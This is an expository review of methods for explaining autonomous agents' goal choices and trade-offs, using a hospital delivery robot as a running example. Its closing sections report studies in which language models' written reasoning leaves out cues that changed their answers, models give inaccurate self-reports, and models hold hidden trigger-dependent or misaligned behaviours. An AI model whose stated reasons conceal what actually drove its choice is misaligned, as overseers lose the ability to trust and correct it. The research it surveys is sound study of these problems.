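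### Why mopping stayed active

In the thesis, Jasinski applies the method to a cleaning robot that moves around a grid. The user asks why the goal of mopping cell (3,2) was active rather than executive in cycle 2. The robot started with 75 units of battery and 65 units of dirt in its tank. Mopping a different cell in cycle 1 left it with 35 units of battery, 85 units of dirt and a broken mop, and it believed all of this when it selected its goals in cycle 2.

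The goal had to become pursuable before it could become executive, so the method looks at why it failed evaluation. Three rules could block mopping, and all three applied:

1. the battery was below 40 units;
2. the tank held at least 80 units of dirt; and
3. the mop was broken.

The method also returns a fourth belief, that there was liquid dirt in the cell. This belief made the robot want to mop. It appears in the result because the blocking rules include it as a condition, so that they apply only when there is something to mop. Jasinski notes that this condition makes the program more efficient but the explanation more confusing.

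Jasinski's thesis then keeps explanations short by looking for minimal sets of conditions that cover everything the user asked about. With only one goal to explain, any one of the four beliefs would be sufficient. Giving only one could mislead the user, because each of the three blocking rules was enough on its own to prevent mopping. Someone told only that the battery was low would recharge it and expect the robot to mop.

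According to the robot's log, recharging alone was not enough for it to mop the cell. It recharged in cycle 3 and emptied its tank in cycle 4, but rested in cycle 5 because the mop was still broken and it had no replacement. When a new mop became available, the robot fitted it in cycle 6 and mopped the cell in cycle 7. The useful answer in cycle 2 would have been that the robot needed more battery, an emptier tank and a new mop.

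The positive pattern also depends on how the programmer wrote the agent. Jasinski compares two programs that make a robot clean the same cell. In one, a rule creates the cleaning goal whenever the robot believes there is dirt. In the other, the programmer gives the robot the goal directly. The robots behave alike, but only the one with the rule can cite the dirt as its reason for having the goal.

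### Comparing two goals

Jasinski and colleagues explain the status of a single goal and leave the comparison of two goals, a different form of contrast, to later work. Their method returns only a set of beliefs from which someone could build an explanation.

Jasinski's thesis is a year older but goes further, covering comparisons between two goals, between the same goal at two times, and between two goals at two different times. In one example, the user asks why the robot swept cell (3,4) in cycle 2 while mopping cell (3,2) was only active. The question is reasonable because this robot ranks mopping above sweeping.

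The method first collects the conditions that would have blocked sweeping but did not hold. These are a battery below 30 units and at least 90 units of dirt in the tank. It then collects the conditions that did block mopping, and keeps those that concern the same kind of thing. This leaves two possible explanations:

- the robot had 35 units of battery, which was enough to sweep but not to mop; or
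- it had 85 units of dirt in its tank, which left enough room to sweep but not to mop.

The method leaves out the broken mop because no rule about sweeping mentions a mop. Jasinski acknowledges this omission. It is serious because the broken mop delayed the job longest, and "sweeping doesn't need the mop, which is broken" is a good answer to the question. A user who wanted the cell mopped would learn more by asking only about mopping.

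Sometimes two goals share nothing that the method can compare. When the user asks why the robot rested instead of sweeping cell (4,2), the comparison returns nothing because resting has no conditions. The method then explains only why the robot did not sweep the cell, which is that the robot did not know of any dirt there.

If both goals passed evaluation, the answer must come from deliberation. The method goes through a list of possible answers and gives the first that applies:

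1. The pursued goal conflicted with nothing, while the other goal did conflict with something.
2. The two goals conflicted, and the agent preferred the one it pursued.
3. The pursued goal was compatible with a third goal, which the agent preferred to the other goal and which conflicted with it.
4. The other goal did not fit with the set of goals that the agent selected.

The answer involving a third goal covers cases where "I preferred it" would be false. Suppose the delivery robot has all four jobs in the table above. Its best choice is to deliver the parcel and water the plants, which takes exactly 60 units and has a total value of 1.2. The teacher asks why it watered the plants instead of mopping. Those two jobs conflict because together they need 65 units. The robot values mopping more than watering, but it watered the plants because it could do that and still deliver the parcel, which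 it valued more than mopping.

The method in the thesis does not choose between possible explanations or put them into words for the user. Like the 2020 paper, the thesis illustrates this method with a worked scenario and reports no test of whether the answers help people.

### Naming what the other goal would exclude

An agent can also explain why it left out a goal by naming what it would have had to give up. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) does this for agents that have more goals than their resources allow. A user who sees a plan can ask why it does not achieve goal $q$, and the answer lists the goals the agent could not achieve if it had to achieve $q$.

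The method also handles sets of goals. For two sets $A$ and $B$, it looks for relationships of the form

$$\bigwedge_{g \in A} g \;\Rightarrow\; \neg \bigwedge_{g \in B} g$$

Any plan that achieves every goal in $A$ must miss at least one goal in $B$. $B$ may contain one goal, or several that the agent could achieve separately but not together.

For the delivery robot's four jobs, the smallest combinations that need more than 60 units are:

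- mopping and delivering (75 units);
- mopping and watering the plants (65 units);
- mopping and emptying the bins (65 units); and
- delivering, watering the plants and emptying the bins (85 units).

If the teacher asks why the robot didn't mop, the robot can answer that mopping would have ruled out all three other jobs. If the teacher asks why it didn't empty the bins, it can answer that it could have done that along with the delivery or the watering, but not both.

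The answer about the bins depends on a conflict among three jobs, any two of which are compatible. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' method records conflicts only between pairs, so it would find none. It would select all three jobs, for a total value of 1.5, and the robot would run out of battery.

An exclusion is also a stronger claim than a comparison with one alternative plan. Krarup and colleagues' planner produces one plan that includes the teacher's foil, and there may be a better one. To show that mopping excludes the delivery, Eifler and colleagues' method must establish that no plan achieves both. They tested the method on adapted versions of standard planning problems and found that computing all the exclusions was reasonably feasible, while computing only those relevant to one question was considerably easier.

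This approach explains in detail why the robot couldn't do every job, but not why it gave up mopping rather than the others. A teacher who hears that mopping would have ruled out three other jobs might reply that a dry floor matters more than all three. The method gives the teacher the information needed to make that judgement, but the robot made its own choice because of its values.

### What must lie behind a preference

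A teacher may object that "I preferred to deliver the parcel" explains very little, since anyone who saw the robot deliver it could have guessed that.

The objection is right if the preference comes from the choice itself. Jasinski's method requires a record of which goals the agent prefers. If the agent has no preferences, the developer must declare that the agent preferred the goals it selected to the ones it did not. Jasinski applies this even to an agent that picks goals at random, which would then explain every choice by citing a preference that played no part in it. Winikoff's algorithm, which infers preferences from choices, has the same weakness.

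An explanation is more informative if it cites a stored value that the agent used to make its choice. If the robot says it made the delivery because delivering had a value of 0.8 and cleaning up the spill had a value of 0.6, the teacher can test that claim by changing one of the numbers. If the claim is true, it rules out other explanations, such as that the robot was saving battery or had not noticed the spill. The teacher can also use it to predict what the robot will do the next time it faces the same two jobs.

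But the teacher still doesn't know why delivery is worth 0.8. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues take preference values as given, so BOB could not answer that question. In Jasinski's case study, the robot ranks its goals by the order in which the programmer listed the rules that activate them. If a user asked why it preferred mopping to sweeping, the only true answer would be that the rule for mopping came earlier in the list. The programmer may have had a good reason for that order, but the robot does not store that reason.

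An agent can usefully explain a preference to the teacher only if it knows what the preference depends on. Suppose the delivery robot values an ordinary delivery at 0.5 and adds 0.3 if the ward has marked the parcel as urgent. It can then say, "I preferred the delivery because the ward marked the parcel as urgent. Otherwise I would have mopped." If the teacher knows that the ward marked the parcel by mistake, they can correct the marking without changing how the robot values deliveries. A teacher who was told only that the robot valued the delivery at 0.8 might lower the value of every delivery, including those that really are urgent.

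The explanation may instead lie in the goal the robot did not pursue. Suppose the robot values mopping at 0.9 where people often walk and 0.6 elsewhere, and it believes the spill is in a quiet corridor. If the corridor is actually busy, the teacher needs to know about that belief, because correcting it would make the robot mop first. Citing the parcel's urgency would give a true reason for the delivery but would not reveal the mistake.

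If the teacher keeps asking why, for example why an urgent parcel adds 0.3, the answer will eventually be that a designer chose the number. In Malle's terms, that choice is part of the causal history of the robot's reasons, and the robot should report it rather than invent a further reason. The teacher then knows that any disagreement is with a person's decision, and can ask that person to defend or change it.

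## Why one objective was given up for another

When the robot left the spill, it gave up a goal completely because it did not have enough battery for both jobs. When it chose its route, it gave up only some time, taking four extra minutes to avoid disturbing two people. The teacher wants to know why it made that trade.

As before, the weights are 1 per minute and 3 per person disturbed, so the short route costs 12 and the long route 10. The robot takes the long route when its weight per person, $w$, is more than twice its weight per minute, which here means above 2. Below 2 it takes the short route, and at exactly 2, which we will call the switching point, the routes tie. The switching point equals the extra minutes divided by the number of people spared, $(10 - 6)/(2 - 0) = 2$ minutes per person.

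A teacher who knows the figures for both routes and sees the robot take the long one can conclude only that its weight is above 2, whether 2.1 or 500. The robot's other choices can narrow the range. If the records show that it disturbed one person last week to save four minutes, its weight was below 4 at the time, and it is still between 2 and 4 if nobody has changed it since.

The weights also mean little without their units. A robot with a weight of 3 per person disturbed and 1 per minute taken seems to give people priority. If its designers measured time in hours, the weight on time would be 60 and the robot would behave identically. The teacher needs to know that disturbing one person counts as much as taking three more minutes.

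### Comparing the plan with a good alternative

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method for explaining this kind of tradeoff. Its example is a robot that crosses a building while trying to limit travel time, collisions and intrusion on the people who work there. An action can have several possible results with known probabilities, so the robot plans with the expected amounts of all three.

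The designer first has to define each quantity in terms that people know. Collisions are events, so the robot reports how many it expects, such as 0.8. Travel time has a standard unit, so the robot reports it in minutes. Intrusiveness has no standard unit, so the designer has to invent penalties for driving through public, semi-private and private areas. A total penalty would mean nothing to a user, so the robot instead reports the number of places where it expects to be "non-intrusive", "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive".

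The planner multiplies each quantity by a weight and looks for the plan with the lowest expected total. To explain the result, the method then takes each quantity in turn and looks for another plan that improves it by a set amount. Let $J_i$ be the plan's expected total for quantity $i$, and $\delta_i$ the improvement required. The method solves the planning problem again with the limit

$$J_i^{\text{new}} \le J_i - \delta_i$$

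and with a much smaller weight on quantity $i$, so that the other quantities mostly decide which plan wins among those that meet the limit. The winner is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no plan improves on it in one quantity without being worse in another. If there were such a plan, it would also meet the limit and have a lower total, so the planner would have chosen it.

For the delivery robot, the search for a faster plan finds the short route. The search for a less disruptive one finds nothing, because the long route already disturbs nobody, and the robot simply reports that. It then fills in a template with the gains, the losses and a verdict:

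> I could arrive 4 minutes sooner by taking the short route, but that would disturb 2 more people. I decided against it because the shorter journey is not worth the extra disturbance.

If the required improvement is tiny, the method may find a route that saves ten seconds, and the user learns little from comparing two nearly identical plans. If it is five minutes, the delivery robot would need a route of five minutes or less, and none exists. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the planner miss the target at a penalty, so it could still offer the six-minute route. They leave open how to set the target and the penalty, but suggest that the target could come from a user's question, such as "why not get there in seven minutes?"

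An alternative can be Pareto-optimal even though no weight would make the robot choose it. Suppose a middle route takes 9 minutes and disturbs one person. If the method searches for a plan that saves at least one minute, it will offer this route. Its total is $9 + w$, which is lower than the long route's total only if $w$ is below 1, and lower than the short route's only if $w$ is above 3. A teacher who likes the middle route might lower the weight to get it, but below 2 the robot would switch to the short route. The teacher would have to set limits instead, such as at most nine minutes and at most one person disturbed.

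### Testing the explanations on people

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice that a robot's priorities differ from their own. They recruited 106 people online and gave each a list of prices to use as their priorities, such as $1 for each second of travel. Each participant looked at three of the robot's plans, decided whether each was the best available at those prices, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. The researchers wrote 16 price lists and paired each with three plans, which made 48 different questions.

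In half of the questions, the robot had planned with the participant's prices, so its plan was the best. In the other half, it had used different priorities. Everyone saw the plan on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also received the explanation, with one to three alternatives. The researchers excluded seven people who gave invalid answers, leaving 49 people without explanations, 50 with them and 297 answers in total.

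The statistical model that the researchers fitted implies these rates of correct answers for a typical participant and question:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The robot shared the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| The robot had different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The paper also mistakenly describes this result as being "3.8 times more likely" to be correct. People who are right 68% of the time cannot become 3.8 times more likely to be right, because their chance of being right would exceed 100%.

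Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points, from about 2.8 to about 3.2. Without explanations, people were wrong more often than not when the robot's priorities differed from theirs, yet they were just as confident as when the priorities matched. A teacher in that position would confidently leave the robot's weights unchanged.

The experiment gives good evidence that seeing alternatives helps, but it doesn't show that the verdict "not worth it" helps. Participants who received explanations could price each alternative from their list and compare it with the robot's plan, without learning anything about the robot's weights. The other group saw only one plan and had to imagine the alternatives. To test the effect of the verdict, researchers would need a third group that saw the alternatives without it.

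A teacher can also agree with a plan without agreeing with the weights behind it. Suppose the teacher thinks that disturbing a person is as bad as taking 2.5 more minutes, while the robot uses 3. Both prefer the long route today. If roadworks outside stretched that route to 11.5 minutes, the robot would still take it, because it counts the short route as 12 minutes, but the teacher would count the short route as 11 and prefer it. Judging today's plan correctly would not have revealed this difference to the teacher.

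### When no amount is enough

*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) gives each of an agent's objectives a priority and a weight. The agent uses the weights to trade off objectives of equal priority, but it never gives up a higher-priority objective to satisfy lower-priority ones, however many there are.

In one example, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It can afford either but not both. Its objective is to leave the shop with as many items as possible, but it has a higher-priority rule against leaving with anything it hasn't bought. It buys the glasses and leaves.

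When the owner asks why something happened, the method first checks that it did happen, and then whether the robot could have avoided it. If so, it makes avoiding it the top priority, plans again, and compares the new plan with what the robot did. This resembles the way Krarup and colleagues force a foil into a plan, but here the comparison uses the robot's own rules. The owner can get three quite different answers:

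- **"Why didn't you buy everything?"** It was impossible, because the robot did not have enough money.
- **"Why did you buy the glasses?"** The robot could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule.
- **"Why didn't you leave with everything?"** The robot could have done so, but only by breaking a more important rule.

The program itself gives less detail. It reports that buying everything was impossible but does not work out why. Its answer about the glasses is better than the one Winikoff's algorithm would give, because it reveals a tie where that algorithm would record a preference for the glasses.

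*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, an earlier paper by Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, puts the answers into a dialogue. When the owner asks how stealing would have been worse, the robot replies that leaving with unpaid-for glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. This only repeats the ranking. The robot has no exchange rate to add, but it could usefully say that no number of extra items would have changed its decision. People who read such dialogues found them easier to understand than two alternatives. However, all three versions used the same method to find the reasons and differed mainly in their wording, so the study supports the wording, as Kasenberg and colleagues point out.

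A delivery robot that ranked avoiding disturbance strictly above saving time would also have taken the long route, so today's choice fits both a weight of 3 and a strict ranking. If the long route took more than 12 minutes, the robot with the weight would switch to the short route, while the robot with the ranking would still go the long way, even if it took an hour.

A large enough weight can lead to the same choices as a ranking. If no detour adds more than 60 minutes, a robot with a weight of 61 per person will always choose as the ranked robot does. But if sparing one person required a two-hour detour, only the ranked robot would take it. Kasenberg and colleagues prefer explicit priorities, partly because a designer may not know in advance how many objects the agent will meet, and partly because priorities keep moral and safety rules visibly distinct from things the agent may trade off.

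Strict rankings can lead to odd choices when results are uncertain. The planner compares expected results, so a robot that ranked avoiding disturbance above saving time would take the long route if there were even a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting someone in the short corridor. A teacher told only that avoiding disturbance was "more important" would probably not expect that. The method for explaining choices does not cover such cases, because it requires each action to have only one possible result.

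### Splitting a learned value into parts

A robot that learned its route from reward has no list of minutes and people to consult. If it learned one number for each action, it would have a value of −10 for the turn towards the long route and −12 for the turn towards the short one. Those values show which turn it prefers but not why.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the agent learn a separate value for each type of reward. The total for an action is the sum of its parts, so the agent can compare two actions part by part:

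| Type of reward | Long route | Short route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | −10 | −6 | −4 |
| People disturbed | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | −10 | −12 | +2 |

The robot can now say that sparing people was worth 6 and losing time was worth −4. A teacher who also knows that the robot expected to disturb two people can work out that it gives each one a weight of 3.

Real reward functions may have ten or more parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter answer. Suppose the long route has two further differences: +1 for fewer bumps and −1 for extra wear on the wheels. The method works in three steps:

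1. It adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
2. It takes the advantages from largest to smallest until they exceed that total. Sparing people is worth 6, so that one advantage is enough.
3. It looks for the fewest disadvantages that make every advantage on the list necessary. To do this, it removes the smallest advantage from the list, adds up the rest, and finds disadvantages that outweigh the sum. Here nothing remains after the removal, so the largest disadvantage, the lost time, is enough.

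The robot would therefore mention people and time and leave out the bumps and the wheels. If the chosen action were better in every respect, both lists would be empty, because there would be no trade-off to explain.

The parts are useful only if they describe what the agent will do. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture, trains each part as if it alone controlled the agent. Before the junction, the part for time would be −6, its value on the short route, while the part for people would be 0, its value on the long route. They add up to −6, but no route takes six minutes and disturbs nobody.

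Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by making all the parts assume the same next action. Let $Q_c$ be the value for reward type $c$. After an action that brings reward $r_c$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent finds the action $a^+$ with the highest total value there and moves each part towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+).$$

When the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action often enough, the parts provably converge to the correct values for the best policy.

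In one test, an agent moves around a grid that contains gold, treasure and cliffs. The agent that used the older method stood next to the treasure and drove into a wall until time ran out. Its separate values for gold and treasure showed that it expected to collect the treasure later and some gold as well, even though taking the treasure would end the run. The two values were based on different futures.

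The researchers also trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. Its designers had added extra rewards for approaching the pad and slowing down, to guide its learning. These are called shaping rewards. Near the pad, they decided almost every choice, although the researchers had expected the penalty for crashing to matter most there. If the agent had said it fired its engine to avoid crashing, that explanation would have been plausible but mostly wrong.

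These were case studies for specialists, and the paper reports no test with other users. The method also has to be in place from the start, because designers must build both the agent and its reward function around it, as *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic methods, in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates their value.

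Separate values take far less memory than the maps of expected states described earlier. For a task the size of the taxi example, two objectives need 6,000 numbers instead of nine million. But the agent no longer records where it expects to go, so a teacher who sees a value such as −6 for "people disturbed" can't tell who those people are or where the agent would meet them.

### Showing what would have happened

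A video can supply some of that detail. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) shows what an agent did alongside what would have followed from its second-best action. In a simulator, the agent takes that second-best action and then follows its usual policy for a few steps.

Two studies tested the videos with agents that drive a simulated car on a motorway. The agents earned different rewards for high speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. One agent, for example, got 8 for speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for the right-hand lane. Participants watched each of three agents in four situations and then judged which of two objectives it prioritised. Each of the 115 participants in the first study saw one type of explanation, while each of the 49 in the second saw three.

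| What participants saw | Correct in first study | Correct in second study |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour only | 31% | Not tested |
| Paired videos | 42% | 40% |
| Bars showing the separate values | 45% | 48% |
| Paired videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

Videos and bars together were significantly better than either alone in both studies, while the difference between videos alone and bars alone was not significant. Practice may have helped participants in the second study, where they always saw the combination last, but it cannot account for the result of the first. The combination probably helped because the bars show how much each objective counted and the videos show what the agent would have gained or lost.

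Amitai and colleagues describe the results for videos alone and bars alone as better than random guessing. That is hard to reconcile with their sample question, which offers two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, but it leaves unclear how much people learned from either explanation by itself.

People did not notice how much the combination helped them. Their confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between explanations. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last of the three types, and some found it confusing. A teacher who chooses the explanation they like best might therefore reject the most useful one.

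The simulator forces only one action, so the delivery robot might turn into the short corridor, then turn round and take the long route anyway. The video would show the teacher a pointless detour instead of the short route. Amitai and colleagues had this problem when they picked situations in which the agent's actions differed most in value. The agents immediately returned to their original path, so the two videos were almost the same. The researchers got better results by picking situations in which the two videos ended in states of very different value, and they suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions in future.

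Their participants also only had to learn the order of an agent's preferences. Someone who knows that a driver prefers speed to changing lanes still does not know how much speed it would give up for one more lane change. Even understanding agents' preferences well may not help people use them. In *GANterfactual-RL*, participants who saw altered images of a game understood the agents' strategies better, but were no better at choosing the right agent for a task.

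### Linking trade-offs to patterns of behaviour

An agent can also make a trade-off through the way it moves, with no single junction at which it chooses. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, look for the patterns of behaviour that favour one objective over another. Their agents receive a pair of weights as an instruction, such as 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for saving energy. The method has four steps:

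1. It records 25 runs of the agent with one pair of weights and cuts them into overlapping stretches of 20 time steps.
2. It sorts the stretches into groups of similar behaviour.
3. It trains a new policy to imitate the agent from all the recordings, and then further policies that each learn without one of the groups.
4. It compares how well these policies do on each objective.

If leaving out a group improves one objective and worsens the other, that behaviour was part of the trade-off. For a simulated two-legged runner with equal weights, leaving out one group raised the score for speed by 34% and cut the score for saving energy by 15%. In videos of that group, the runner took small, slow hops. Leaving out another group, in which it took long, fast strides, cut speed by 29% and raised energy saving by 11%. The short hops were therefore how the runner saved energy, and the long strides were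 how it gained speed. (The paper's discussion reports the result for the hops the wrong way round, but its table and its description of the videos agree.)

The third group fits less well, because leaving it out raised the speed score by 24% even though the researchers describe its strides as fast too. The effect of removing a group depends on the recordings that remain as well as on the behaviour in that group, so the results do not directly show which objective a movement serves.

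Some behaviour served both objectives. A simulated four-legged robot had to travel as far as possible both north and east, and one group of recordings showed it moving diagonally. Without that group, it scored about 13% lower in one direction and 14% lower in the other. If a teacher asked why the robot had gone diagonally, the answer would be that this gave up little of either objective.

The comparison explains an imitation of the agent, which can differ from the original. With equal weights, the imitation of the runner scored about 10% lower on speed than the agent it copied. The method also requires training another policy for every group. Rajapakse and colleagues did not test whether the results help users.

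If the method were applied to many deliveries, it might show that the robot takes longer and disturbs people less when it avoids occupied corridors. But no description of the robot's usual behaviour would explain why it took today's detour.

### Whether "not worth it" only restates the weight

"Four minutes are not worth disturbing two people" only repeats what the choice already showed, just as "I preferred to deliver the parcel" did. The rest of the explanation is informative, because the teacher may not have known that the robot considered the short route, expected to meet two people there, or took disturbing people into account at all. The teacher can also use the figures to calculate the switching point of two minutes per person, which the template does not state.

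What the teacher still lacks is the weight itself, and so how close the decision was. A robot with a weight of 2.1 and a robot with a weight of 500 would give the same explanation word for word. The first would switch routes if the long one took 15 seconds more, and the second would accept a detour of over 16 hours. If the robot states its weight, it can also say what would have changed its mind:

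| What might change | Actual figure | The robot takes the short route if |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each person disturbed | 3 | it is below 2 |
| Length of the long route | 10 minutes | it is more than 12 minutes |
| Length of the short route | 6 minutes | it is less than 4 minutes |
| People in the short corridor | 2 | there is one person or nobody |

Each row changes one figure and keeps the others fixed. A good short answer would be: "I count disturbing one person as three extra minutes. I would have taken the short route if I counted it as less than two, or if only one person had been there."

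This answer gives the teacher more information than the choice did, and the teacher can test it. They can ask one of the two people to leave the corridor and have the robot repeat the delivery. If the robot still goes the long way, its account was wrong or incomplete. The teacher can also use the answer to decide what to correct. If they think disturbing a person is as bad as one extra minute, they need to lower the weight from 3 to below 2 to change this decision. Lowering it to 2.5 would leave the decision the same.

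Switching points are harder to calculate for a learned policy. Based on the separate values of +6 and −4, the robot would apparently switch once the part for people shrank by a third, which again gives a weight of 2. That is exact only if the robot would act the same way after the turn under the new weight. With a lower weight on disturbance, it might also cut through an occupied lobby later, which would change the values of both routes. Changing the weight in the reward function also has no effect on a finished policy until someone retrains it.

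### Where the weight came from

The switching point shows what the weight of 3 does, but not why it is 3 in the first place. Someone set it, or a program calculated it from data. (For a language model, researchers would first have to recover the weights from its choices or its own reports.)

Designers often choose such numbers for the behaviour they produce. Amitai and colleagues tried different rewards until their three agents drove in noticeably different ways. They had not decided that speed was worth eight times as much as keeping to the right-hand lane. The spacecraft's shaping rewards were there to help it learn. If the delivery robot's designers raised the weight until people stopped complaining about the robot, it should say so. Otherwise, a teacher might take the weight of 3 for a considered judgement about the people in the corridor and hesitate to change it.

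There is more reason to think a weight represents what people want if a program learned it from their choices, but those choices usually fit a range of weights. Suppose the designers watched how hospital staff chose between routes and found that the choices fitted any weight between 2 and 4. The program picked 3 because it was in the middle. On today's figures, any weight in that range above 2 leads to the long route, so the staff's choices support the robot's decision. If the long route took 11 minutes, a weight of 2.2 would favour the short route and a weight of 3 the long one. The staff's choices would then be consistent with either route, and the robot would be relying on the program's pick. It should tell the teacher this and ask which route they prefer.

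## Language-model agents that report their own reasons

Suppose the hospital replaces the delivery robot's planner with a language model. The model reads the instruction "deliver parcels, mop up spills and avoid disturbing people", checks the battery and the map, and calls software tools that drive the robot. The robot delivers the parcel by the long route and leaves the spill. When the teacher asks why, the model answers, "I valued the delivery at 0.8 and the mopping at 0.6, and I count disturbing one person as three extra minutes."

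The old robot could have read those numbers from its memory. Nobody gave the new one any numbers, and the model generated them in the same way as the rest of its text. They may describe how it chooses, or they may just be plausible figures for a hospital robot. Its fluency doesn't help the teacher decide, because it could have defended the short route just as fluently. (If the language model only passes jobs to a separate planner with stored values, the methods described earlier still explain the planner's choices.)

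### Where the explanation comes from

The teacher can get an explanation from reasoning the model wrote before it acted, a report it gives afterwards, or a summary of its recorded actions.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect what the model does. If the robot wrote "two people in the short corridor, so go round" before it called the navigation tool, that is some evidence that the people affected its choice. But the text may leave out another influence, or give reasons for a choice that the model would have made without them.

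A report that a model gives after it acts cannot have influenced the act. The model may repeat its earlier reasoning, if it can still see it, or infer a likely reason from what happened, as an outsider would.

A summary of the episode record is the best source for what the agent did and when. The record may show that the agent opened the map and then turned left, but not that it turned left because of the map. The person or model writing the summary has to infer that.

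### Asking models for weights they have learned

To check a model's report, researchers need to know the true answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, arranged this by training known preferences into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini:

1. They made up the preferences of 100 characters, each of whom had one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100.
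2. They trained the models on 50 choices per character. The training data showed which option each character chose but never gave the weights.
3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character, and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the estimated ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could not have produced this result, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Without the extra training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

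The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for preferences that nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people describing how heavily they weigh different factors is about 0.80.

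These results show that a report can contain real information about a model's preferences, but at a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. A teacher with a record of 50 choices would do better to run the regression, which the researchers treated as the more trustworthy measure.

The reports also describe general preferences, which may not explain a particular act. Nobody knows how the models arrived at their reports. They may have examined their own decision process, or training may have given them both the preferences and a stored description of them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) and Plunkett and colleagues both treat this question as open.

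The same question arises for an earlier experiment that Plunkett and colleagues built on. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices, without describing the choices as either. When later asked how it decided between lotteries, a model trained on risky choices answered "risk-seeking". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as proof that the model had access to its own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are less certain, since learning to take risks might also have taught the model to call itself risk-seeking.

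Later work suggests that such self-descriptions can change along with behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models described themselves as more harmful after training had made them so, and as less harmful after further training had corrected them. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models trained on code than in those trained on trivia. Self-descriptions are less reliable when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger, according to research cited in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). A robot that avoids people only at night might therefore describe itself less accurately than one that always avoids them.

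### When models learn the choice but not the report

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of different sizes. All of them learned to choose as the characters would, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended weights and those behind their choices. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new weights. The reports of two smaller models correlated negatively with their behaviour, so they would have misled a teacher who relied on them.

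Even the largest model learned to make good choices before it learned to report its reasons. Early in one training run, the correlation was 0.82 for its choices but only 0.25 for its reports. Later, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. A model's good behaviour therefore doesn't show that it can explain itself.

Atkinson and colleagues found a possible reason. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and during training the learned preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce reports may be able to use them. In a smaller model that could not report accurately, restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much better.

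The researchers also compared 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. For each model, they measured the similarity between the components important for making a choice and those important for reporting its weights. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same information as the choices, although the evidence so far comes only from models with simple, artificial preferences.

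### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test how complete a model's written reasoning is by adding a cue that changes its answer and checking whether the reasoning includes the cue. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions and six types of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so detailed reasoning isn't necessarily complete.

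*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 openly available models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the cue between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three reasons: the new cues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new test counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement. The counting method clearly matters, because two methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same responses. A teacher therefore could not apply either study's rate to another agent.

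Models also acknowledged some types of cue more often than others. The rate was 79.4% for cues that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% for an expert's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. A teacher's remarks may work like an expert's opinion. If the teacher has mentioned liking the long route, the robot may take it for that reason but cite only the people in the corridor when it explains its choice.

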